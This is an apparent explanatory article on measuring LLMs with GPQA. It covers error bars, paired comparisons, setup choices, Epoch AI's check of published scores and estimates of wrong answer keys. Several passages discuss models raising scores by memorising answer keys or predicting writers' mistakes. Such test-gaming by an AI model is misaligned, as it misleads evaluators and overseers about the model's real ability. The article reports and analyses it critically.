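Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on GPQA in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*. They trained copies of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They gave one copy of each model about 462,000 solutions to maths problems and no science, and another about 512,000 solutions from science and engineering.

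The team also tested how a model does when given the facts it needs. They used DeepSeek-R1 to extract general facts from its own reasoning on each question, leaving out anything that referred to the answer options, and put those facts before the question. A manual check of facts from 300 reasoning traces found none that gave away the answer.

| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.3% | 28.1% |
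| After maths-only training | 39.5% | 36.2% |
| After science training | 41.6% | 39.0% |
| Original, with DeepSeek-R1's facts | 47.2% | 43.6% |
| After maths-only training, with the facts | 53.5% | 53.8% |

The original models' scores correspond to 158 and 126 correct answers out of 448, so they probably come from GPQA's main set and aren't directly comparable with Diamond scores.

Training on maths alone raised science scores by 4 and 8 points. To check whether the models had simply learned more science facts, the team tested the original and maths-trained versions on facts that appeared in the maths-trained models' reasoning. The originals knew these facts about as well, with the original Qwen scoring 72.3% and the maths-trained version 73.0%, and the Llama versions scoring 70.9% and 68.9%. The originals also did better when given these facts than when given facts from their own reasoning.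 So the training had made the models better at recalling relevant facts they already knew, as well as at using them.

Supplying DeepSeek-R1's facts helped more than either kind of training, by 12 and 15 points. Working out which facts matter is often much of the difficulty of a question, and DeepSeek-R1's list already identifies them, so this result doesn't show that small models mainly lack knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that can't find it. The gains from facts and from maths training roughly add together, so neither seems to substitute for the other.

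The experiment is limited as evidence about o1, because these models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions and not by reinforcement learning. *General-Reasoner* (2025) did use reinforcement learning, on the base version of the same Qwen model, and raised its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 47.7% to 58.9%. That is only 1.9 points above the 57.0% scored by Qwen's ordinary instruction-trained version. On GPQA, Li and colleagues measured General-Reasoner at 35.9%, less than a point above the ordinary version. Reinforcement learning evidently doesn't guarantee a large gain on GPQA, at least for a model this small.

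Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They test this by sampling the untrained model many times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) took 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after the training. The untrained model solved every one of them at least once in 64 tries, though a single try succeeded only 23.5% of the time. Much longer training raised accuracy further, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the paper doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can add new abilities.

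This test doesn't work on GPQA, because with four options, random guessing will almost certainly produce the right answer at least once in 64 tries. Majority voting is a rough alternative. Voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o from 50.6% to 56.1%, about a fifth of the way to o1's 77.3%. With voting, o1 scored 78.0%, so on at least 21.9% of the questions its most common answer was right and GPT-4o's was wrong. On those questions, o1 did more than give GPT-4o's most common answer more consistently. However, OpenAI hasn't said which base model it built o1 from, so some of the difference may predate the reasoning training.

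## Why one model gets different scores: sampling noise and test setups

Google reported a GPQA Diamond score of 86.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch AI measured 84.8%, and Vals AI lists 80.8% for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp", probably an earlier, experimental version. Some of a spread like this comes from chance and the rest from the test setup, meaning the prompt, the sampling settings, the tools and the rule for extracting the answer from the model's output.

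### The standard error on 198 questions

A model scores 1 or 0 on each question. If its chance of being right is p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p). Over n independent questions the variances add up to np(1 − p), and turning the total into an average divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

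SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For Diamond, n is 198.

| Score | Standard error | 95% range (1.96 standard errors either side) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 points | ±7.0 |
| 70% | 3.3 points | ±6.4 |
| 85% | 2.5 points | ±5.0 |
| 95% | 1.5 points | ±3.0 |

One question is worth 0.5 points, so the standard error is about five questions at 85% and three at 95%.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a test's questions as a random draw from an unlimited supply of similar ones and defines a model's "true" score as what it would get on the whole supply. Rein's team selected Diamond's questions by filtering rather than at random, but the assumption still makes sense for a reader who wants to know how good a model is at graduate science, not just how it does on these 198 questions.

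The 95% range in the table relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this method works badly for small question sets and scores near 100%. A model with a perfect score gets a range of zero width, as if its ability were certain. In their simulations with 100 questions, ranges that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, an older formula that works better for extreme scores. For Gemini 4 Argon's score of 96.5% (191 of 198), the bell curve gives a range of 93.9% to 99.0%, and the Wilson interval gives 92.9% to 98.3%.

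### Why a two-point lead means little

Suppose model A gets 172 questions right (86.9%) and model B gets 168 (84.8%). If the two results came from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the gap would be the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 3.5 points. Two equally good models would show a gap of two points or more over half the time. A lead would have to reach about seven points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

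Because both models answered the same questions, a better test is to compare their answers question by question. Suppose both were right on 158 questions and both wrong on 16. Those 174 questions don't help show which model is better. On the other 24, A alone was right 14 times and B alone 10 times. If the models were equally good, each of the 24 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 10 would come up 54% of the time. So there is still no evidence that A is better, but the standard error of the gap is now 2.5 points, and a lead of about five points would be enough to count as evidence.

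The 24 disagreements are invented but typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that on many tests, the gap between two models' scores on the same questions has about the same standard error as a single model's score. For models scoring 85% on Diamond, that means about 25 disagreements.

With one run of each model, a lead of five questions or fewer (2.5 points) can't pass the 5% significance threshold. The strongest case for a five-question lead is that A got five questions right that B missed, and B never beat A on any question. If the models were equally good, the chance of all five differences favoring the same model would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. The ten best models in Vals AI's table are within 2.3 points of each other.

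Long leaderboards also make false positives more likely, because K models make K(K − 1)/2 pairs to compare. The 26 models above 90% in Vals AI's table make 325 pairs, so if all of them were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would turn up about 16 "significant" differences. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired tests to many models by fitting one statistical model to all the scores together.

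### What repeated runs can fix

A language model samples its words, so it can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Let x be its chance of getting a particular question right. The variance of a score over n questions splits into two parts:

variance = (variance of x across questions + average of x(1 − x)) / n

If x is the model's chance of answering a given question correctly, the variance of x across questions measures the noise from the choice of questions, since another draw might have contained easier ones. The average of x(1 − x) measures the noise between runs. Asking each question K times and averaging the results divides the variance between runs by K but doesn't reduce the noise from the choice of questions.

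In Miller's worked example, the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions, and two thirds of the variance in its score comes from noise between runs. Asking each question twice removes a third of the total variance, and asking four times removes half. Repeats can't remove more than two thirds.

Strong models' scores on Diamond seem to vary less between runs than that. Epoch AI reports a standard error of 2.2 points for GPT-5's 84.5%, while the formula for a single run gives 2.6. Averaging runs removed about a quarter of the variance, so most of the uncertainty in GPT-5's score probably comes from the choice of questions.

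Repeats are much more useful for comparing two models. A hard draw of questions lowers both scores, so that noise partly cancels in the gap between them. Noise between runs doesn't cancel, because it is independent for each model. Wang found that it is usually the larger part of the noise in paired comparisons. In his example, HumanEval, which is close to Diamond in size with 164 coding problems, the smallest significant gap between two models near 50% was 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. Miller calculates a similar gain for a hypothetical set of 198 questions, the same size as Diamond. With one answer per question from each model, an evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 13.2 points. With ten answers each, the evaluator has the same chance of detecting a gap of 7.5 points.

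Miller advises against suppressing the noise by setting the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word. If a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another right 40% of the time, at a temperature of zero it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its accuracy then varies more between questions, which in his example triples the part of the variance that repeating the questions can't remove.

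A temperature of zero didn't make answers consistent either. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, asked GPT-4o every Diamond question 100 times at that setting. It got about 47% of the questions right in at least 51 attempts, but only about 30% in all 100.

Repeated answers to the same question also shouldn't be counted as separate questions. Vals AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking)* (2025) reports a score of 75.25% with a margin of ±2.17 points. The standard error formula gives 3.1 points for 198 questions and 2.17 for 396. Vals AI tests every question with two prompts, so it apparently treats the two answers as separate questions. The correct standard error is between 2.2 and 3.1 points, depending on how often the two answers agree.

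### Choices that move a score

Vals AI averages two runs, one that gives the model only the question and one that puts five solved examples before it. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Benchmark*, the examples raised most models' scores by about 2 to 5 points, so an evaluator who leaves them out would probably get somewhat lower scores than Vals AI for the same model. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 74.2% with examples and 75.8% without, a difference of three questions, which is well within the noise.

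*Wording.* Meincke and colleagues opened the question with "Please answer" in one condition and "I order you to answer" in another. The change moved GPT-4o's share of right answers by 61 points on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Over all 198 questions, the effects cancelled out and the totals didn't differ significantly. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested giving a model a scientist's profile, using 280 questions from SuperGPQA, another graduate-level set. The gains in three runs were 1.8, 0 and 0.4 points, so a small prompt effect on a total can vanish on a second run.

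A model's score depends on the pass rule. Under pass@1, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time adds 0.6 to its expected score. Under majority voting over many answers, the same question adds almost 1, while a question on which the model usually picks the same wrong option adds almost nothing. Voting therefore raises the scores of models that usually answer correctly but are inconsistent, which may be why it added five points to o1-preview's score and less than one to o1's.

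Meincke and colleagues' stricter rules lower scores. They conclude that GPT-4o doesn't significantly beat random guessing when it must answer a question correctly in all 100 trials, but they compare it with a 25% baseline. Someone who guessed afresh each time would almost never get 100 out of 100 on any question. The 25% baseline only fits a guesser who picks an option once and repeats it, so their result shows that GPT-4o is inconsistent but gives little evidence about whether it knows more than a guesser.

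A model's score depends partly on its thinking budget. OpenAI's o3-mini, for example, gained almost ten points between low and high reasoning effort. Models don't always run at the setting an evaluator requests. *Scientific Agents* requested "minimal" thinking, but the provider kept returning reasoning text, so the comparison with "low" thinking couldn't show what reasoning contributed. Output limits matter too. Vals AI lists a cap of 8,192 tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic allowed up to 64,000 tokens of thinking for the score it advertised.

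*Tools.* With web search, a model might find a copy of the question and its answer, which is why OpenAI labelled GPT-5 pro's 88.4% as "without tools". On a different test of 60 problems, *Scientific Agents* withdrew credit from some correct answers that broke its rule about looking things up, so the score depended on that rule as well as on the model.

A model's score depends on which subset of questions is reported. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on the whole of Diamond, with 96.5% in physics (83 of 86 questions) and 76% in chemistry and biology combined (85 of 112). An advertisement that quoted only the physics score would be accurate but misleading.

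*Order of options.* The sample question about two energy levels has the same four options wherever it appears, but their order varies. Vals AI puts the right answer at C in its bare prompt and at D in its prompt with examples, and Meincke and colleagues also put it at D. If a model leans toward one letter when it is unsure, the order changes its score. Neither team reports how large that effect is on Diamond. Shuffling the options on each run would turn that preference into noise that averaging can reduce, while a fixed order would have the same effect on every run.

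A model's score can depend on how the test extracts its answers. Vals AI searches each response for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". GPT-4o tended to add formatting marks that this search couldn't handle, so Vals AI told it not to use any. Without that instruction, correct answers would have counted as wrong.

The prompt can have a similar effect. When Meincke and colleagues removed the instruction about answer format, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini. They conclude that formatting is consistently important, but their figures support this only under strict scoring rules. When a question needed only 51 right answers out of 100 to count as correct, removing the instruction made no significant difference to either model.

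### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8%

These choices had an unusually large effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

| Source | Score | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | 75.3% | One attempt with each of two prompts, averaged |
| RankedAGI | 78.2% | Probably one attempt per question |
| Anthropic | 84.8% | Best of many attempts, chosen by a second model |

Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explains the 84.8% score. Anthropic used computing power equivalent to 256 separate attempts at each question, and a model trained to score answers picked the one to submit without seeing the answer key. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a LessWrong post, notes that Anthropic also reported ordinary single-attempt (pass@1) results. The 78.2% comes from *Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking*, an entry on RankedAGI, a site that collects benchmark results,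 so it is weaker evidence than the other two scores.

If 78.2% is right, choosing among parallel attempts added 6.6 points, or 13 questions. The remaining three-point gap between RankedAGI and Vals AI is about one standard error, so sampling noise could explain it, as could the prompts and the output cap.

*Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) interprets a gain from parallel attempts as a sign that at least one of the model's attempts follows a correct path, and that better checking could find it. On GPQA this is weak evidence, because repeated guessing can also produce the right letter. The gain on GPQA depends on whether the scoring model can recognise a sound solution. Anthropic found that its scoring model kept improving results after majority voting had stopped helping, which is possible because a scoring model can choose an answer that most attempts did not give.

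Anthropic disclosed the method and wrote that the released model didn't offer it. The 84.8% is therefore a fair measure of what Anthropic could get from Claude with a great deal of computing power, but customers should have expected 75% to 78%.

### Epoch AI's check of developers' figures

Epoch AI tested whether published scores like these are inflated. For each of eight developers, it took the best model for which it had its own Diamond result and compared that result with the published one. The table's last column is 1.96 times Epoch AI's standard error.

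| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap | Smallest gap the test would flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
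| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

Epoch AI divided each gap by its standard error and looked up how often chance alone would produce a ratio that large. The probability was at least 32% for every model, so none of the gaps was statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that developers rarely overstate their scores systematically.

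The test can rule out little more than large inflation. A published score four points too high would have passed for every model except Grok 4. Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers used majority voting to raise their scores, but voting gave o1 only 0.7 points, a gain too small for this test to detect.

Part of the weakness comes from the standard error that Epoch AI used, which includes noise from the choice of questions. The developer and Epoch AI gave the model the same 198 questions, so that noise cancels, leaving only the noise between runs and the differences in setup. For GPT-5, the noise in a single run is perhaps 1.3 points, judging by how much averaging reduced Epoch AI's standard error. A test based on that would flag a gap of about three points instead of 4.3, but it still would not flag GPT-5's gap of 1.2 points. A proper paired test would need the developers' answers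 to each question.

Epoch AI also ignored the noise in the developer's own run, which makes its test more likely to flag an accurately reported score. For most of these models, the noise it wrongly included is probably larger than the noise it ignored.

Mistral didn't publish a GPQA score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside evaluator that Mistral had endorsed. Six of the seven scores that came from developers were higher than Epoch AI's. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower, a split at least this uneven would happen one time in eight, so this is at most a hint of a small bias. If there is a bias, it may be because developers know which prompts suit their models.

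Epoch AI included only one model per developer, which left out the most striking case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Anthropic it chose Opus 4.1, whose published score was close to Epoch AI's own.

### Reading the odd rows of a leaderboard

In Vals AI's table, the September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored five points lower with thinking on than with it off. Noise could produce a gap of that size between two equally good setups, but this one is more surprising because thinking usually helps.

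The response times in the same table suggest that Gemini 2.5 Flash was thinking both times. It took 19 seconds per question with thinking turned off and 24 with it on. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model from the same month, went from 7 seconds to 21, and Claude Opus 4.5 went from 14 to 139. An April preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 57.6% without thinking, and a 24-point rise in five months would be remarkable for a model that still answered without it. The most likely explanation is that the setting to turn thinking off had no effect, as happened in *Scientific Agents*. The five-point difference would then come from noise, or from some difference in budget that the table doesn't show.

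Grok 3 Mini Reasoning also appears twice at the same price, with scores of 79.3% and 73.0%. The higher-scoring run took 41 seconds per question and the other took 14. An earlier version of Vals AI's page lists 79.0% for the model's "High Reasoning" mode, so the 73.0% row is probably a lower effort setting with its label missing.

Very low scores from recent models are also suspect. Mistral Medium 3.5 got 34.9% and took over four minutes per question, while the older and smaller Mistral Small 3.1 got 44.2%. Laguna M.1 got 27.0%, barely above chance, and took five and a half minutes. A model that reasons for minutes and still scores near chance may have run out of output tokens before answering, or written its answers in a form that the search rule missed.

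Some scores don't fit the number of questions. With two answers to each of 198 questions, every score should equal a whole number of correct answers out of 396. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 81.63% doesn't, but it equals 320 out of 392, so Vals AI probably left out four answers. That hardly changes the score, but a leaderboard that drops failed responses from some models and marks them wrong for others would favour the models whose failures it drops.

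### Published recommendations on error bars

Miller recommends that evaluators report the number of questions and the standard error with every score. For comparisons of two models, Miller also recommends reporting the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the models' answers. For a perfect or near-perfect score, the Wilson interval described by Bowyer and colleagues is a better choice than the standard error.

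Wang asks leaderboards to release the result for every question, ideally with several answers per question, so that outsiders can run paired tests. Without those results, readers can use his rule of thumb, which takes the standard error of one model's score as the standard error of the gap between two models. For scores around 85% on Diamond, that means ignoring any lead below five points. *evalci* (2026) provides free software that runs paired tests, corrects for multiple comparisons and treats repeated answers to a question as a group.

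*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Solomon Messing's 2026 finding that typical evaluation pipelines produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* gives fuller disclosure, listing the number of questions, the number of repeats and the grading method for each test in the company's index. HLE-Diamond, with 1,000 questions, gets one run, while a physics test with 40 questions gets five. The extra runs reduce the noise between runs, but not the error from having only 40 questions. If the difficulty of those questions were spread as evenly as in Miller's example, the choice of questions alone would leave a standard error of 4.6 points.

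Under Miller's assumptions, an evaluator needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap between two models, even with no noise between runs. He therefore suggests that new sets contain at least 1,000 questions. HLE has 2,500, while GPQA's main set has 448 and its Diamond subset has fewer.

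## Wrong answer keys in GPQA and the highest score they allow

The specialists who wrote GPQA's answer keys may have made mistakes. How much the best models can still improve their scores on GPQA Diamond depends on how many of its keys are wrong.

The second validator had criticised the wording about Kraus operators in the quantum computing question. The public argument began when Twitter users spotted problems with the same question and doubted GPQA as a whole. David Rein replied in *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?*, a post on a New York University blog, that he was confident many more questions contained mistakes.

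Rein also wrote that one coefficient in the same question should be √(3/4 − 3p/4) instead of √(1 − 3p/4), where p is the strength of the noise. His correction seems to be mistaken. The squares of the four coefficients must add up to 1. In the usual textbook form of this process, the other three coefficients are each √(p/4), so their squares add up to 3p/4, and the first must be √(1 − 3p/4), as in the question. If the question's mathematics has an error, it is probably somewhere else.

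A physicist told Rein that the keyed option was still recognisably right despite the question's flaws, because the result has to depend linearly on the original state and the weights of its terms have to add up to 1. Experts can therefore still reach the keyed answer to a flawed question, so there may be many more flawed questions than wrong keys.

### Expert agreement as an estimate of the ceiling

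Rein estimates the ceiling from how often expert validators agreed with the question writers. The rate was 74% on the extended set, counting cases where validators admitted a mistake as agreement. He concludes that at most the remaining 26% of questions could be faulty, since some validators probably made mistakes without noticing. He therefore treats scores on the extended set as a measure of scientific ability only up to 74%.

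Diamond's admission rule doesn't guarantee that every question in it is sound, because a validator can pick the keyed option for a wrong reason. Rein therefore puts the sound share between 74%, the figure for the unfiltered set, and 100%. He guesses that such accidental matches are rare, but says this is only an intuition. The only way he can think of to measure them is to have writers and validators talk through each question.

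A rough calculation shows what his guess depends on. If 26% of the extended set is faulty, and each validator picks the keyed option on 25% of the faulty questions, as a blind guesser would, validators must match the key on 91% of the sound questions to reach 74% agreement overall. Both validators would then match a faulty key on 1.6% of all questions (0.26 × 0.25²) and a sound key on 61% (0.74 × 0.91²), so only about 2.6% of the questions that pass would be faulty.

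If validators pick a faulty key half the time, the same calculation gives 11%. That could happen if they learned the same misconception as the writer, perhaps from the same textbooks, and asking more experts with the same training wouldn't help much. Removing questions that non-experts tend to get right also raises the faulty share a little, because non-experts usually get faulty questions wrong.

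### The ceiling formula

Let e be the share of faulty questions, meaning those on which correct reasoning does not lead to the keyed option. Let m be the rate at which a model picks the keyed option on them anyway. A model with perfect knowledge gets all the sound questions right and a fraction m of the faulty ones, so its expected score is

ceiling = (1 − e) + e·m = 1 − e(1 − m)

An observed score s then limits how many questions can be faulty. If the model's true score is s, the ceiling must be at least s, which gives

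e ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − m)

For GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% in Artificial Analysis' test, the numerator is 3.7%. The value of m depends on what is wrong with the question. If one of the other options is right, a perfect model picks it, so m is 0. If none of the options is right, a random choice among the four gives m = 0.25. If the writer's mistake is easy to guess, m could be 0.5 or higher.

Models rarely decline to answer a faulty question. *BSBench* (2025) replaced the correct option in Diamond questions with the text "This is a sample answer", and models still chose a letter in nearly every response. Claude 3.7 flagged a possible error in one question and then answered B.

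| Rate of matching faulty keys (m) | Largest faulty share (e) | Questions out of 198 | Questions, allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7% | 7 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 10 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 7.4% | 15 | 22 |

The last column allows for sampling error, since a model may by chance match more faulty keys than its usual rate predicts. It gives the largest number of faulty questions that would still leave a perfect model at least a 5% chance of getting 191 or more right in one attempt. This allowance raises the limit from 4.9% to 6.6% of the set at m = 0.25, and from 7.4% to 11.1% at m = 0.5.

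The ordinary standard error for 198 questions, about 1.3 points at this score, would be the wrong correction because it includes noise from the choice of questions, while e describes these particular 198. Averaging several attempts reduces the effect of luck only if the model's answers to the faulty questions change between attempts. Artificial Analysis probably did average several attempts, because no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 96.3%.

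The bound assumes that GPT-6 Astra answered every sound question correctly. If it missed some, the faulty share is smaller than the table allows, so the bound still holds. An error in m, however, can change the bound a lot. If only 74% of Diamond were sound, GPT-6 Astra would have needed to match the key on 86% of the faulty questions to score 96.3% ((0.963 − 0.74)/0.26). Unless models match wrong keys that often, Rein's guess that Diamond is near the top of his range looks right.

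### Scoring above the ceiling

In Rein's account, a model that has reached the ceiling can improve further mainly by predicting question writers' mistakes. Some mistakes follow a pattern, such as a common misconception or an obvious typing error. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one example, Jake brought 6 balloons to the park and then bought 3 more there, and the question asks how many he brought. The answer key has 9 instead of 6, but anyone who has seen many school exercises can guess that the writer added the two numbers.

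Such mistakes can recur throughout a set. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which didn't cover GPQA, found many answer keys that treated percentage growth and depreciation as linear when they are exponential. A model that learned to do the same would gain points on those questions but become worse at arithmetic.

Rein thinks that predicting other people's mistakes is a useful skill in itself. His argument also assumes that models learn to answer the questions with correct keys before they learn to match the wrong keys. If they learn both at once, some of the gain in scores well below the ceiling also comes from matching mistakes.

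On Diamond this could add only a little to a score, but the leading models' scores are close together. With ten faulty questions, raising m from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 2.5 questions, or 1.3 points, to a score. GPT-6 Astra leads Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Artificial Analysis puts at 95.3%, by one point.

A model can also score above the ceiling by memorising the answer keys. If it saw the questions with their keys in training, it can reproduce the wrong keys along with the right ones, so m approaches 1 and the score no longer gives a useful limit on e. *VeRA* (2026) found that 16 models averaged 79.3% on Diamond and 79.4% on rewritten variants of its questions. This is some evidence against heavy memorisation, although language models checked the variants' answers.

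Wrong keys can also help detect memorisation, because a model that hasn't seen them is less likely to match them often. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, tested this on benchmarks that ask a model to pick the best of several responses. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which developers use to score responses, matched 78% of the keys they had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. They consider this a reason to inspect its training data, not proof of memorisation, because a model can share a benchmark's biases without having seen its answers.

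### Audits of individual questions

Land and Bikel mainly aimed to find wrong keys in Diamond and six other benchmarks. They used item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the same results. Their test-takers were 114 models, from very small ones to the strongest available. Stronger models match the key on a sound question more often than weaker ones do, but they match a wrong key less often because they find the real answer.

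For each question, the researchers fitted two curves to the models' results. In one, the chance of matching the answer key rises to 100% for the most capable models, and in the other it falls to zero. They flagged the questions that the falling curve fitted better, which were 874 of about 19,000 across all seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 judged that 81% of the flagged questions had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest.

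Their analysis covered 165 of the 198 Diamond questions and flagged six, or 3.6%. Land and Bikel call all six false positives, but they had assumed from the start that every GPQA key was right, because they had no specialists to judge them. They suggest that weaker models guess on these questions while stronger ones settle on a plausible wrong option. The six are best read as a list of questions to check:

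- One asks for the product of a Cope rearrangement, a reaction that breaks one single bond, forms another and moves two double bonds. Following those steps leads to the keyed product, so this key looks sound.
- One asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars. The key is about 12.6, while the models' favourite is about 3.9. The two differ by a factor of 10^0.5, so the dispute is probably over one term on the logarithmic scale that astronomers use for abundances. An astronomer could settle it quickly.
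- One asks which molecule has a certain threefold symmetry. The models prefer triisopropyl borate, which is flexible, so its symmetry depends on how its three arms are turned.
- Two ask for judgements, about the most common sources of hidden errors in genomics and about the best first step in a drug study. Specialists could reasonably disagree on both.
- One asks what a researcher would see first under the microscope in an experiment on mouse embryos.

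If all six keys were wrong, and the remaining 33 questions had wrong keys at the same rate, Diamond would have about seven wrong keys, the most that GPT-6 Astra's score allows at m = 0. The method misses a wrong key when strong models share the question writer's misconception, because they match the key more often as they improve and the question looks sound.

*Humanity's Last Hallucination* (2026), a report by an independent researcher, claims a far higher rate, with at least 26% of Diamond questions faulty (26.8% elsewhere in its summary). That would be 51 to 53 questions. The report calls such benchmarks "noise generators". The researcher started from questions that models failed, had two models judge them, reviewed the cases by hand and checked some of the mathematics by computer. The report attributes the faults to factual errors, missing parameters and transcription mistakes.

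If a quarter of Diamond's keys were wrong, the best models would have to match those wrong keys about 86% of the time to reach their scores. A quarter of the questions could still contain a flaw, since many missing parameters and copying errors still let a reader work out the intended answer, as in the Kraus question. Specialists could use the ten example cases and logs published with the report to find out how many of the faults affect the key.

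Using model failures to find faulty questions also needs care, because most failures may be the models' own mistakes. *MMGist* (2026) manually checked 695 questions about images that all 12 of its models got wrong, and found defects in only 27.8% of them.

A plateau in scores can be mistaken for a ceiling. Daily News' *Audit of Major LLM Benchmarks Reveals 12% of Questions Were Broken*, an unsigned summary that doesn't name the auditor, reports that up to 12% of the questions in GPQA and two other sets were broken, and attributes a limit of 92 to 93% on Diamond to them. Models have since scored above 95%, so the limit was at least partly due to the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) uses the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling. This is convenient for comparing many benchmarks, but on Diamond the estimate would have risen with every new record.

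### Is a test with known errors still useful?

Rein responds that errors in the answer key reduce a benchmark's useful range at the top but don't affect the results below that. He considers validity more important, meaning whether the test measures what its users care about. He argues that cheaper methods, such as scraping questions from the internet or having models write them, often produce a worse test even though the answer key has fewer errors.

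The effect of errors on a comparison between two models supports him for most of GPQA's history:

measured gap = (1 − e) × gap on sound questions + e × difference in m

If 5% of questions have wrong answer keys, a true gap of 20 points between two models appears as 19, provided both match the wrong keys equally often. No plausible number of wrong keys could have produced the rise from GPT-4 to o1. Near the highest possible score, differences in how often models match wrong keys account for most of the gap between them. If two models answer every sound question correctly, but one matches 20% of the wrong keys and the other 60%, the second leads by two points without knowing more science.

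Critics of flawed benchmarks mostly worry that errors distort comparisons between models. According to *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, as many as one in twenty benchmark questions is invalid, which can make weaker models look better than they are. GPT-6 Astra's score on Diamond allows about the same error rate at m = 0.25. Errors are a more serious problem for HLE, where *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* gives a rate of about 30% and a later check by the set's makers gives about 18%.

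In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test, are broken, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe to release. An answer key that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the more dangerous error in a safety decision. GPQA has less influence on such decisions than it once did, because nearly every leading model passes it, so it can't show that any of them lacks the ability it tests.

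Rein's defence rests on GPQA's validity, which another critic disputes. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the questions test information retrieval beyond what search engines can do. Correcting the answer keys would not address this objection, but evidence from reasoning models partly does. More thinking time raised the scores of OpenAI's models on GPQA but not on questions about obscure facts, so GPQA must measure more than retrieval.

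Both sides could accept a corrected version of the set. Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken* proposes audits by AI and small, numbered corrections, so that readers know which version a score comes from. Evaluators who kept their models' answers could rescore old models without running them again. Deciding which questions to correct is difficult. If an auditor removes questions because the best models fail them, those models' scores rise whether or not the keys were wrong.

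New specialists who answered the questions without seeing the key would avoid that bias. At GPQA's rate of $100 an hour, having two specialists each work for an hour on each of the ten or so questions that a top model misses would cost about $2,000, but would only find wrong keys that differ from the model's answers. Checking all 198 questions the same way would cost about $40,000, a third of what Rein's team spent on the original set, and could also find wrong keys that match models' answers.

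## June 2024 to April 2025: harder replacement sets

Correcting a set's answer key gives scores at most a few more points of room to rise. To add more room, designers had to make the test harder, and three teams did so between June 2024 and April 2025. MMLU-Pro dropped MMLU's easy questions and gave the rest more answer choices. SuperGPQA covered many more fields, and HLE accepted only questions that models at the time got wrong.

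### MMLU-Pro: more options and harder questions

Scores on MMLU had stalled by early 2024, when most leading models scored 86 to 87%, about the same as GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suspected that having only three wrong options per question made shortcuts too easy, that the questions tested knowledge more than reasoning, and that faulty questions lowered the highest score a model could reach.

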